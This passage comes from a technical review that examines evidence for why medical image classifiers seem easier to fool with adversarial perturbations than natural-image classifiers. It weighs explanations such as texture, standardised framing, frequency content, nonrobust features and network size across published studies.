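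Saliency maps often hide this difference, because researchers tend to rescale each map so that its brightest point equals 1. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) scaled their maps from 0 to 1 in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. If Ma and colleagues did the same, their maps show where each network is sensitive but not how sensitive it is.

The maps also depend on the network. Mouton and colleagues compared two networks on a single CT slice of a kidney. The ordinary network's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly under attack, while the adversarially trained network's map stayed stable and concentrated on the relevant anatomy. Both networks processed the same slice, with the same texture, so the difference must have come from training.

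Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that network design also matters. The study used Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that contribute most to a network's answer. For skin and retinal images, ResNet-50's maps stayed the same under attack, while those of InceptionResNetV2, another convolutional network, changed greatly and were often nearly inverted. Like Ma and colleagues, Wasserman examined only a small selection of images, but the contrast is a good reason not to infer a property of skin or retinas from one network's maps.

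It is also hard to say which areas are irrelevant to a diagnosis. In Wasserman's skin images, the attack on ResNet-50 made dense changes in a ring and sparse ones inside it. Dermatologists examine a lesion's border as well as its centre, so this pattern may not mean that the model was sensitive to the wrong place.

In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) mainly studied why attacks on medical images are easy to detect, but they also compared sensitivity in medical and natural images more directly. They used ten steps of BIM at 1/256 to push the average activation in a given layer of ResNet-50 as high or as low as possible, regardless of the network's prediction. The activations changed by a larger ratio for retinal photographs and chest X-rays than for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

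This test is better evidence than a few maps because it applies the same procedure to all four datasets. But a ratio depends on its starting value. Ma and colleagues observed that medical images produce simple patterns in the network's intermediate layers, often covering only a small region. If the average activation starts out lower for medical images, the same absolute change gives a larger ratio. The test also doesn't isolate texture, since the four networks learned different tasks from different images.

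*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how datasets affect robustness, describes a study that attributes the weakness of medical classifiers to distinctive biological textures and to the relative simplicity of the images. An image can be both textured and simple if its texture is fine and repetitive and its overall layout is plain, but testing this explanation requires a precise definition of "texture".

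A proper test would start with a numerical measure of texture, such as the amount of fine-scale variation in brightness. Researchers could then check whether the more textured images within one dataset have larger gradients and fail at smaller budgets. They would need doctors' outlines of the lesions, and outlines of the objects in the natural images, to find out whether the sensitivity lies outside the relevant area. The most convincing step would be to smooth away texture that has no diagnostic value, retrain the network and attack it again.

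### Does standardisation make images fragile?

Radiographers position every patient in much the same way, so chest X-rays vary far less in framing and colour than everyday photographs do. An article on malaria microscopy, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, credits Dong and colleagues with arguing that this uniformity may make medical images easier to attack. It attributes a related argument about the similar backgrounds of retinal OCT scans to another group. The idea is that a network trained on such uniform images has not been exposed to much variation, so even a small change takes an image outside the range of its training data.

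The argument is too broad as it stands, because uniform framing alone clearly doesn't make a network fragile. The handwritten digits of MNIST are centred, similar in size, and white on black, which is about as standardised as images can be. Yet the MNIST network was by far the hardest to attack of the five that Joel and colleagues tested.

Natural images, like medical ones, are easily moved away from the training data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the real photographs of one ImageNet class occupy roughly 20 independent directions out of a possible 150,528. Almost any small change to a photograph's pixels therefore moves it away from real photographs. Medical images may occupy even fewer directions, but that would barely change the number that lead away from them. Salvatore and colleagues, who tested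 no medical images, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the networks, which confidently assign a class to an enormous range of images that no person would recognise. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 did so along more than 130,000 directions.

A model in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) helps to state the standardisation argument more carefully. The model has two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points, with averages at +μ and −μ and the same spread. If the pixel values vary independently, the best classifier gives each value a weight of μ/σ², where σ is its standard deviation. A value that hardly varies within a class can therefore get a large weight even if the classes differ only slightly in that value.

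Suppose an image has just two values, A and B, measured in steps of the 0–255 scale.

| | Value A | Value B |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages, relative to the midpoint | +20 and −20 | +1 and −1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 20 | 1 |
| Weight, μ/σ² | 0.05 | 1 |

Either value alone gives the right answer 84% of the time, and together they give it 92% of the time. A typical image has a combined score of 0.05 × 20 + 1 × 1 = 2, and changing both values by ε lowers that score by 1.05ε, so a change of 1.9 steps is enough to reach the boundary. The attacker would need 20 steps if the classifier used only A, so adding B made the classifier more accurate but about ten times easier to attack.

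Standardisation keeps the standard deviation of B small. If framing and lighting varied as they do in everyday photographs, B might have a standard deviation of 20, and a class difference of one step either way would be almost useless to a classifier. In this version, uniform images are fragile because they let a classifier use faint differences. Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for their model. For a given total amount of variation, an attacker limited by L2 distance can do least damage when the variation is equal in every direction.

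MNIST is compatible with this account, because its classes also differ by large amounts at many pixels. Measurements are needed to find out whether chest X-rays contain more useful faint differences than photographs do, since the model can't be used to determine this.

### Changing the pixels but not the task

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested whether the distribution of pixel values can affect robustness when the task stays the same. They altered CIFAR-10 and MNIST images while keeping the content recognisable, then trained and tested new networks on each altered version of the datasets.

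For CIFAR-10 they changed the saturation, which in their usage means how close pixel values lie to 0 or 1:

x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At level p = 2 the image doesn't change. Higher levels push pixel values towards black and white, and lower levels pull them towards the middle. For example, values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.28 and 0.72 at level 4, but 0.48 and 0.52 at level 1. The next table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks without an attack, and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks under PGD at 8/255.

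| Saturation level | Ordinary network, no attack | Adversarially trained network, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original images) | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |

The ordinary networks classified the five versions about equally accurately, but robust accuracy more than doubled from the first to the last. On MNIST, smoothing the digits, which adds intermediate greys, reduced robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 from 95.1% to 83.1%, while rounding every pixel to black or white raised it to 98.1%. The accuracy of ordinary networks on unattacked digits stayed between 98.5% and 99.3% across these changes.

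Contrast probably explains part of the effect, since the same perturbation budget does less when pixel values lie further apart. But Ding and colleagues showed that distance between classes, the idea behind label sharpness, can't explain all of it. They reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until the classes were as close together as in the smoothed digits. Robust accuracy was still 94.6% for the original digits and 98.6% for the black-and-white ones, compared with 91.3% for the smoothed ones.

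Ding and colleagues also ruled out a simpler explanation, that pixels which are already black or white can change in only one direction and so leave the attacker less room. When they let the attack go beyond the valid pixel range, robust accuracy barely changed, falling from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original CIFAR-10 images and from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully black-and-white ones.

One comparison by Ding and colleagues also bears on texture. They took Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and made a second version that kept only the edges. On this version, ordinary accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. This fits the view that fine shading makes images easier to attack, though Ding and colleagues think the likely reason is that the edge pictures contain only two pixel values.

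These results make it plausible that image statistics contribute to the robustness gap between medical and natural images. Ding and colleagues changed robustness by adjusting brightness alone, and medical images go through similar adjustments. When developers prepare a CT scan, for instance, they choose which range of tissue densities to spread between black and white. A narrower range increases the contrast of the tissue inside it, so two groups could measure different robustness on the same scans.

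These experiments don't establish how large any such effect would be in medicine. Ding and colleagues used no medical images and measured robustness only in adversarially trained networks, whereas most of the evidence for the medical gap comes from undefended ones. A simple test would be to match the brightness and contrast of X-rays and photographs, train a network on each, and attack both.

### Frequency content

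Another way to describe image statistics is by frequency. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves of different widths. Low frequencies correspond to broad changes, such as gradual shading across a lung, and high frequencies to fine detail and noise. People recognise images mostly by their low frequencies, while networks can also use high ones. *It Is All About Data* describes research that traces adversarial examples to this difference.

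The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* applies the idea to medicine, treating the low accuracies that Joel and colleagues found under attack as a sign that medical networks rely heavily on high-frequency patterns. But a fall in accuracy doesn't show which frequencies caused it. A network that relied on faint, broad shading could also fail under perturbations of the same size.

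*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) filtered adversarial perturbations by frequency and found that both the low-frequency and high-frequency parts harmed ordinary networks. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, but the balance varied a great deal between datasets, apparently because white-box attacks adapt to the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) found that robust networks associate labels with low frequencies, while ordinary networks use middle frequencies much more.

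*It Is All About Data* found that images with more low-frequency content were more susceptible to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many different images. If X-rays are smoother than photographs, they might be more susceptible too, which could favour the medical explanation. However, the medical studies compute a separate perturbation for every image, so the finding may not apply to them.

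To link frequency to the gap in vulnerability between medical and natural images, researchers would need to measure the spectra of both and show that the difference predicts robustness. They could also remove the same band of frequencies from both kinds of image, retrain the networks and see whether the gap closes.

### Do medical networks rely on nonrobust features?

Value B in the two-value example is a nonrobust feature, a pattern that helps predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues define this formally. Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and let f(x) be a feature with an average of zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

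E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if this remains true after the attacker has made the worst allowed change:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

E is the average over the dataset. With a budget of two steps, A passes the second test because its average agreement with the label falls only from 20 to 18, while B fails because its average falls from 1 to −1. Ordinary training doesn't penalize B, since it rewards anything that improves accuracy.

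To show that real networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a training set:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose another class at random, such as "dog".
3. Attack the image within a small budget until the network classifies it as a dog. It still looks like a cat to a person.
4. Label the altered image "dog", and do the same with the rest of the training set.
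5. Train a new network on these images and labels, then test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

The visible content of the new training images no longer predicts their labels. If the new network can still recognise real dogs, it must have learned from the perturbations, which must contain patterns also found in images of real dogs.

On CIFAR-10, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every class received a fixed wrong label, so all cats were labeled as dogs, for instance. A network that learned from the visible content would be consistently wrong on the test images, but the network trained on these labels still scored 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

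Mouton and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. They trained a 16-layer convolutional network from scratch on images 32 pixels wide, and made the perturbations with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common diagnoses don't dominate the score.

On PathMNIST, a set of pathology images, the network trained only on nonrobust features scored 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of chest X-rays, it scored 81.62%, where guessing would give 50%. The other three networks also scored well above chance. Medical images therefore contain nonrobust features that carry a good deal of diagnostic information.

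Mouton and colleagues then used adversarial training to discourage networks from using such features. This reduced balanced accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points, for example from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST. But the networks withstood AutoAttack at 4/255 far better than ordinary networks and those trained only on nonrobust features, which scored practically zero. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the adversarially trained networks.

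| Dataset | Type of image | No attack | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Pathology slide | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-ray | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal OCT | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | Abdominal CT | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

So these images also contain enough robust information for fairly accurate classification, even under perturbations several times larger than those that defeated the undefended medical networks of Ma and colleagues. Robust features were also more reliable when image quality changed. On images with blur, noise, altered contrast and other artificial corruptions, the ordinary OctMNIST network averaged 27.72% and the adversarially trained one averaged 60.90%. Adversarial training improved performance on corrupted images for every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST.

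How much accuracy a network loses when it is made robust may depend on the training method and the amount of data. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* found no significant difference in AUC between ordinary and adversarially trained networks on large collections of X-rays. That result required separate batch normalisation for clean and adversarial images, because batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network according to their average and spread, which differ between the two.

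These results don't show that medical networks rely on nonrobust features more than natural-image networks do. Mouton and colleagues included no natural images, and the older results suggest no obvious difference. As a rough comparison, a network trained with only nonrobust features available achieves about 62% of ordinary training's advantage over guessing on both PathMNIST (from the figures above) and CIFAR-10, and a larger share on Restricted ImageNet. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, so the close match between PathMNIST and CIFAR-10 is partly luck, but it doesn't support the idea that nonrobust features are peculiar to medical images.

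The experiment also doesn't measure how fragile the features are. A budget of 4/255 includes both patterns that an attacker can reverse with a change of 0.3/255 and patterns that require ten times as much. Undefended medical networks fail near the lower end of that range, so researchers would have to compare the domains there. They could run the relabelling experiment on matched medical and natural datasets and gradually reduce the budget. If a new network still learned something useful from medical perturbations at budgets where it no longer did from natural ones, nonrobust features would help explain the gap.

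Texture and other image statistics might not account for every successful attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit nonrobust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of network weights. These bugs would contribute nothing to the relabelling experiment, because they contain no pattern that real images of the target class share. A medical network could have more of them than a natural-image network even if both datasets contained equally useful and fragile features.

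## Are the networks too large for the task?

Ma and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of medical images partly to texture but more to the network. They argue that ResNet-50, which was designed to sort photographs into a thousand classes, is overparameterised for most diagnoses, meaning that it has far more adjustable weights than the task needs. On their account, this makes the loss rise steeply around each image, so a tiny change can reverse the answer. If they are right, smaller networks should be harder to attack, and using them should narrow the gap between medical and natural images.

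### Loss landscapes around a few images

As part of their case that the networks are too large for medical images, Ma and colleagues averaged the output of one middle layer of ResNet-50 over all its channels, which are separate maps that respond to different patterns. The averages looked simple for medical images and complex for natural ones. Ma and colleagues inferred that the network learns simple patterns from medical images, which don't require a deep network. But an average over hundreds of channels can look simple even if individual channels respond to fine detail.

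The other part is a set of loss landscapes, which plot the loss as a surface around one image. Each point on the surface is an altered image:

x′ = x + ε₁g + ε₂g⊥

Here g is the sign of the loss gradient for the network under test, and g⊥ is an adversarial direction taken from separately trained networks. Ma and colleagues raised ε₁ and ε₂ from 0 to 8/255 and plotted the loss for each combination. Increasing ε₁ while ε₂ is 0 is the same as running FGSM with a larger perturbation. The loss surfaces were extremely steep around the medical images and flat around the natural ones.

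These plots can't show that network size is the cause, because Ma and colleagues didn't vary it. A steep loss surface also isn't independent evidence of vulnerability, since an attack works by raising the loss. Larger logits would make the surface steeper without making the network any easier to fool, just as they would increase the rise in loss that Konz and Mazurowski measured.

The plots also cover too wide a range of changes. The medical networks failed below 1/255, and the region where both changes are that small takes up only 1/64 of the plot's area. The flat surfaces also can't be typical of ImageNet pictures. Benz and colleagues found that FGSM alone cut an ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.1% at 3/255, so for most pictures the loss must rise considerably along the first axis. A few pictures resist FGSM at much larger budgets, and a small selection could easily include some of them.

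Ma and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues for the claim that a sharp loss usually comes from using an overly complex network on a simple task. But when Mądry and colleagues varied network size, larger networks were more robust to one-step attacks, even with ordinary training.

### A five-layer network against four ResNets

Medical classifiers often don't need a large network to be accurate. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found that simple, lightweight networks performed about as well as standard ImageNet designs on two large medical imaging tasks. Starting from ImageNet weights also brought little benefit. They measured accuracy only on unaltered images, so their results don't show whether the smaller networks are harder to attack.

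Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested this directly. They used one of the simple designs from Raghu and colleagues, a five-layer convolutional network called CBR-LargeT, and four ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. The three tasks were:

- detecting pneumonia in 5,863 chest X-rays
- detecting melanoma in about 17,800 dermoscopy images
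- sorting 84,495 retinal OCT scans into three diseases and "normal"

They resized every image to 224×224 and trained every network from random weights ten times per task, each time on a different split of the data. They then attacked about 150 test images per class with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD, with full access to the model. Both attacks targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

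The article gives budgets from ε = 0.01 to ε = 10 without stating the unit. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, but ε can't be on that scale, because ε = 1 would let an attacker replace the image with any other. Rodriguez and colleagues write the adversarial training budgets as 3/255, 1/255 and 10/255, so one unit of ε is almost certainly 1/255. Results on handwritten digits are consistent with this. In *Toward Security and Privacy Enhanced Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that extends the study, Rodriguez (2023) reports accuracies above 97% at ε = 10, which would be impossible if the attacker could change every pixel at will.

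The table gives average accuracy over the ten training runs.

| Network | X-ray, no attack | X-ray, PGD at 1/255 | Dermoscopy, no attack | Dermoscopy, PGD at 0.1/255 | OCT, no attack | OCT, PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.43% | 88.37% | 96.40% | 92.63% | 96.30% | 78.35% |
| ResNet-8 | 97.43% | 15.07% | 95.53% | 53.30% | 95.53% | 55.85% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.46% | 7.10% | 95.03% | 38.17% | 95.03% | 35.23% |
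| ResNet-32 | 97.41% | 0.43% | 95.07% | 41.83% | 95.07% | 37.98% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.90% | 0.83% | 95.20% | 43.63% | 95.20% | 36.13% |

The five networks were about equally accurate without an attack, but under PGD on chest X-rays, CBR-LargeT's accuracy was 88.37% and ResNet-50's was 0.83%. An undefended medical classifier can therefore keep most of its accuracy at a perturbation of 1/255, depending on the network. Rodriguez and colleagues advise developers who can't defend a model to choose the smallest one that is accurate enough.

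In the table, the four ResNets have exactly the same clean accuracies on dermoscopy as on OCT, so one set is probably a copying error. The dissertation labels the dermoscopy results ε = 0.2, but its text elsewhere gives 0.1. Neither problem affects the ranking under attack. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the budget for each task that gave the widest margin between the most and least robust networks, so CBR-LargeT's lead is smaller at other budgets.

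### Fewer layers, but not fewer weights

Robustness did not fall steadily from ResNet-8 to ResNet-50, as it should have if smaller networks were safer. ResNet-8 had the highest accuracy of the four under PGD on all three tasks, but the other three followed no consistent order. On dermoscopy, accuracy under attack rose slightly with each step from ResNet-20 to ResNet-50. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points for both ResNet-32 and ResNet-50. On OCT, ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-8 under FGSM, at 68.65% compared with 63.85%.

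CBR-LargeT has the fewest layers, but that doesn't make it the smallest network. A convolution slides small windows of weights, called kernels, across its input. With kernels k pixels wide, c input channels and f output channels, it has k² · c · f weights. CBR-LargeT uses 7×7 kernels throughout, with 32 output channels in the first layer and twice as many in each layer after that. For a colour image, its convolutions contain

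49 × (3·32 + 32·64 + 64·128 + 128·256 + 256·512) ≈ 8.5 million weights

The convolutions of a standard ResNet-50 contain about 23.5 million parameters. Rodriguez and colleagues don't give counts for the shorter ResNets, but the dissertation explains that they were made by removing layers from a standard ResNet-50. That network has 16 blocks of three layers each, plus one layer before them and one after. The shorter networks' names fit this pattern, with 10 blocks in ResNet-32, 6 in ResNet-20 and 2 in ResNet-8.

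ResNet-50's first layer and two of its narrowest blocks would contain about 0.15 million convolutional weights. With two of its widest blocks instead, the total would be about 8.0 million. ResNet-8 should therefore have fewer weights than CBR-LargeT, whichever two blocks remained. ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 could have more or fewer, depending on which blocks were left.

On chest X-rays, ResNet-8 kept only 15.07% accuracy under attack, against 88.37% for CBR-LargeT. The number of weights can't explain this difference, which is the largest in the study. The number of layers might contribute, but going from eight to five is a small change for such a large effect.

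The two designs differ in several other ways. ResNets have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and give the loss gradient a more direct route back to the image. CBR-LargeT has no skip connections. It also applies max pooling after every convolution, while a standard ResNet-50 does so only once, near the start. Max pooling is an unlikely cause, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it gave no protection in their experiments.

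Kernel size is a more promising explanation. Most of ResNet-50's kernels are 1×1 or 3×3. A 7×7 kernel can average more neighbouring pixels, and such averaging is one way a network can cancel the advantage a large image gives an attacker. It is unknown whether CBR-LargeT's 7×7 kernels learned to do this.

A more recent comparison also favours large kernels, but not small networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) ran AutoAttack on three dermoscopy classifiers. EfficientNet and MobileNet, two lightweight designs, kept 0% to 7% accuracy, while ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with some transformer features, kept about 74%. ConvNeXt also uses 7×7 kernels, and the study concludes that depth and kernel size matter more than speed. The 74% is hard to compare with other results because it is higher than the accuracy of any of roughly 20 undefended ImageNet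 networks under AutoAttack at only 0.26/255.

Image preparation may matter as well as network design. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) examines the effects of both in ResNet variants for brain MRI, and whether adversarial images made for one network fool another.

### Would a stronger attack shrink the lead?

A network can appear robust because its gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial images. On chest X-rays, FGSM left CBR-LargeT with 88.83% accuracy and PGD left it with 88.37%, so 20 small steps achieved barely more than one large one. The loss may be so close to linear for perturbations up to 1/255 that a single step is nearly optimal, or both attacks may have followed misleading gradients and missed adversarial images.

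The other results make misleading gradients less likely. On OCT, PGD lowered the accuracy of CBR-LargeT by about ten percentage points more than FGSM did, so the network's gradients were useful to the attack there. Switching from FGSM to PGD also widened CBR-LargeT's lead over ResNet-50 on every task: from 79 to 88 percentage points on X-rays, from 44 to 49 on dermoscopy and from 20 to 42 on OCT.

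But when there are more than two classes, this version of PGD may miss a wrong class that is easier to reach, because it targets the least likely one. In the dissertation's CIFAR-10 tests, which have ten classes, PGD with a budget of 1/255 left a six-layer network with 84.03% accuracy, while FGSM left it with 76.43%. PGD had the same budget and 20 steps, so it must have missed many of the adversarial images that FGSM found. The six-layer network's accuracy was 18 points higher than ResNet-50's under PGD, but only 10 points higher under FGSM.

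On OCT, which has four classes, an attack that could succeed with any wrong answer might therefore reduce CBR-LargeT's lead. The X-ray and dermoscopy tasks have only one wrong answer per image, so this change would make little difference there. AutoAttack would be a better test for all three tasks because it includes untargeted and black-box attacks. It would probably lower the 88.37% somewhat, but it would have to succeed on far more images than PGD did to remove an 88-point lead.

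### The same ResNets on photographs and digits

Network size can explain the gap between medical and natural images only if it reduces robustness more on medical ones. Rodriguez's dissertation helps test this by applying the same attacks to ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, including versions of both datasets with only two or four classes to match the medical tasks. The six-layer network replaces CBR-LargeT.

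The plain network was also the most robust on CIFAR-10, so its advantage is not limited to medical images. With two classes and a perturbation budget of 2/255, it kept 87.30% accuracy under PGD, compared with 71.13% for ResNet-8 and 52.90% for ResNet-50.

Two pairs of tasks have the same number of classes, but their results conflict on the gap between medical and natural images. The first pair is chest X-rays and two-class CIFAR-10. Under attack, ResNet-50 had 0.83% accuracy on X-rays at a budget of 1/255, but 52.90% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The plain networks had 88.37% and 87.30% at the same respective budgets, so most of the difference disappears, as Ma and colleagues would predict.

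The second pair is OCT and four-class CIFAR-10, both attacked with PGD at 2/255.

| Network | OCT | CIFAR-10, four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network (five or six layers) | 78.35% | 75.98% |
| ResNet-8 | 55.85% | 46.60% |
| ResNet-20 | 35.23% | 42.81% |
| ResNet-32 | 37.98% | 33.48% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.13% | 33.63% |

The medical images were not easier to attack overall in this comparison. Four of the five designs were slightly more robust on the OCT scans than on the natural images, even though the scans were far larger, which should have helped the attacker. The weak form of PGD makes the absolute robustness figures too high, but it was used on both kinds of image.

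Results for the same network also varied widely between medical tasks. ResNet-50 kept 36% accuracy on OCT at a perturbation budget of 2/255, and 44% on dermoscopy at about a twentieth of that budget. It had nearly the same number of weights for both tasks, so most of the difference must come from the images, the labels or the training.

The MNIST results are harder to reconcile with the idea that oversized networks are fragile on simple tasks. ResNet-50 is far larger than it needs to be to tell two digits apart, yet it kept 97.27% accuracy on that task under PGD at 10/255. The dissertation likewise objects that if simple data made networks fragile, MNIST networks should fail under the smallest changes, but they need the largest. ResNet-8 was the least robust of the five networks on the two-digit and ten-digit tasks. On the four-digit task, however, the plain network kept 93.25% accuracy and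 the ResNets only 48% to 66%, so the MNIST results are mixed.

Konz and Mazurowski used matched two-class tasks, so any surplus of weights over what two classes require would have been the same for medical and natural images. That surplus can't by itself explain why the medical networks were more vulnerable. It could help explain the difference if the medical tasks were simpler in some other way, but the test losses suggest that the chest X-ray task was harder than the CIFAR-10 one.

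### When extra capacity helps

Adversarial training requires a network with enough capacity to fit a more complicated boundary than standard training does. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points from two classes that a straight line can separate. Under an L∞ attack, each point becomes a small square containing every position the attacker can move it to. The line may cut through some of these squares, so a boundary that avoids them all has to bend.

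One study tested whether larger networks are better at resisting attacks. It started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first convolution and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. It also compared a CIFAR-10 ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. When the networks were trained against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, the loss on adversarial images fell as capacity increased. The smallest networks assigned every image to the same class under this training, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

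This doesn't contradict the finding that a small network can be more robust after ordinary training, because a large network learns to use its extra capacity for robustness only through adversarial training. The two studies also changed network size in different ways, with Mądry and colleagues making networks wider and Rodriguez and colleagues removing layers.

Rodriguez and colleagues trained their four ResNets adversarially too, but not CBR-LargeT. The table shows the results.

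| Network | X-ray, no attack | X-ray, PGD at 10/255 | Dermoscopy, no attack | Dermoscopy, PGD at 1/255 | OCT, no attack | OCT, PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.01% | 82.14% | 88.14% | 82.37% | 78.12% | 47.28% |
| ResNet-20 | 88.27% | 74.05% | 89.56% | 74.49% | 71.01% | 62.56% |
| ResNet-32 | 84.92% | 72.96% | 88.02% | 80.01% | 62.77% | 57.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.90% | 61.11% | 89.64% | 74.92% | 88.67% | 67.95% |

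On OCT, ResNet-50 was the most robust and ResNet-8 the least, as the argument about capacity predicts, but on X-rays the reverse was true. Much of ResNet-50's advantage on OCT came from its clean accuracy, which fell by only about 7 points in adversarial training, while the other three networks lost 17 to 32. Their losses resemble the failure of small networks that Mądry and colleagues describe, except that ResNet-32 lost more than ResNet-8.

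Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the network with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust after adversarial training, or the smallest network if clean accuracies are similar. This rule is tentative at best because they tested only four networks on three tasks and reported no repeated runs. The training attack was also fairly weak, since its steps added up to only 50% to 70% of the budget.

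To explain why the plain network was more robust after ordinary training, Rodriguez and colleagues compared saliency maps. CBR-LargeT's maps concentrated on the area relevant to the diagnosis, while ResNet-50's were more scattered. But a concentrated map is not a reliable sign of a robust network. After adversarial training, ResNet-50's maps were more concentrated than ResNet-8's on all three tasks, yet ResNet-8 was more robust on two of them. On CIFAR-10, the maps for the plain network and ResNet-50 looked similar before an attack, although ResNet-50 was much easier to fool.

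Rodriguez and colleagues also drew decision boundaries, in which ResNet-50's images lay closer to the boundary than CBR-LargeT's. They used t-SNE to compress each network's final features to two dimensions, then trained a separate nearest-neighbour classifier to draw the boundary. They acknowledge that the compression loses information. Because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances accurately, an image near the line in the plot may be far from the network's real boundary. Measuring the smallest change that fools each network would test their explanation more directly.

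To isolate the effect of network size, researchers could build networks with the same kernels, pooling and connections, and vary width and depth separately. They could train one copy of each network on medical images and another on natural images of the same size, then attack every copy with AutoAttack to see whether extra capacity increases vulnerability more for medical images than for natural ones.

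## Does the answer change with the attack?

The studies relevant to the medical gap used different attacks, budgets and measures, and two of the six in the table attacked no natural images. In the table, "Two classes" means that the targeted and untargeted forms of the attack are the same.

| Study | Attack | Goal | Budget | Measure | Natural images under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
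| Finlayson and colleagues | PGD | Two classes | 0.02, scale not stated | Accuracy | None |
| Ma and colleagues | FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW | Untargeted | 0.2/255 to 5/255 | Accuracy, and budget for 99% success | None (borrowed figure from targeted attacks) |
| Joel and colleagues | PGD | Untargeted | From about 0.26/255 | Accuracy | CIFAR-10, MNIST |
| Yao and colleagues | BIM | Shift one layer's activations | 1/256 | Relative change in activation | CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
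| Rodriguez and colleagues, with Rodriguez's dissertation | FGSM, PGD | Targeted, least likely class | 0.01/255 to 10/255 | Accuracy | CIFAR-10, MNIST |
| Konz and Mazurowski | FGSM | Two classes | 1/255 to 8/255 | Rise in loss | ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST |

Medical and natural images can be compared within each of the last four rows, because both faced the same attack. Comparing one row with another is harder. The PGD results of Ma and colleagues and of Joel and colleagues both give accuracy under an untargeted attack, so they can be compared with each other and with the ImageNet results of Benz and colleagues, provided the pixel scales agree. The two-class results of Rodriguez and colleagues can be included too, but their OCT results can't, because aiming at the least likely of four classes makes the attack weaker. A rise in loss or a change in activation can't be converted into accuracy.

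### What a single step can miss

FGSM follows the loss gradient at the original image and spends the whole budget in one move. It can therefore step over an adversarial image. Let m be the network's margin, measured in logits, which is negative when the answer is wrong. Suppose that along the direction FGSM chooses, the margin after a move of t/255 is

m(t) = 0.3 − 2t + 2t²

The margin starts at 0.3, falls steeply to −0.2 at t = 0.5, where the network gives the wrong answer, and returns to 0.3 at t = 1. FGSM with a budget of 1/255 moves straight to t = 1 and fails, although any move between about 0.18/255 and 0.82/255 would have worked. PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step and settles near t = 0.5. Because FGSM can overshoot in this way, accuracy under FGSM can stay flat, or even rise, as the budget grows.

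The gradient can also vanish. For two classes, the loss gradient equals the margin's gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on p, the probability of the true class:

∇L = −(1 − p) ∇m

If the network gives the right answer a probability of 99.99%, the factor is 0.0001. A small factor alone doesn't affect FGSM, which uses only the sign of each entry. But in a network with a single yes-or-no output, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1 once the score passes about 17. The gradient is then zero everywhere, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged and the image counts as robust. PGD can fail in the same way because it uses the same loss.

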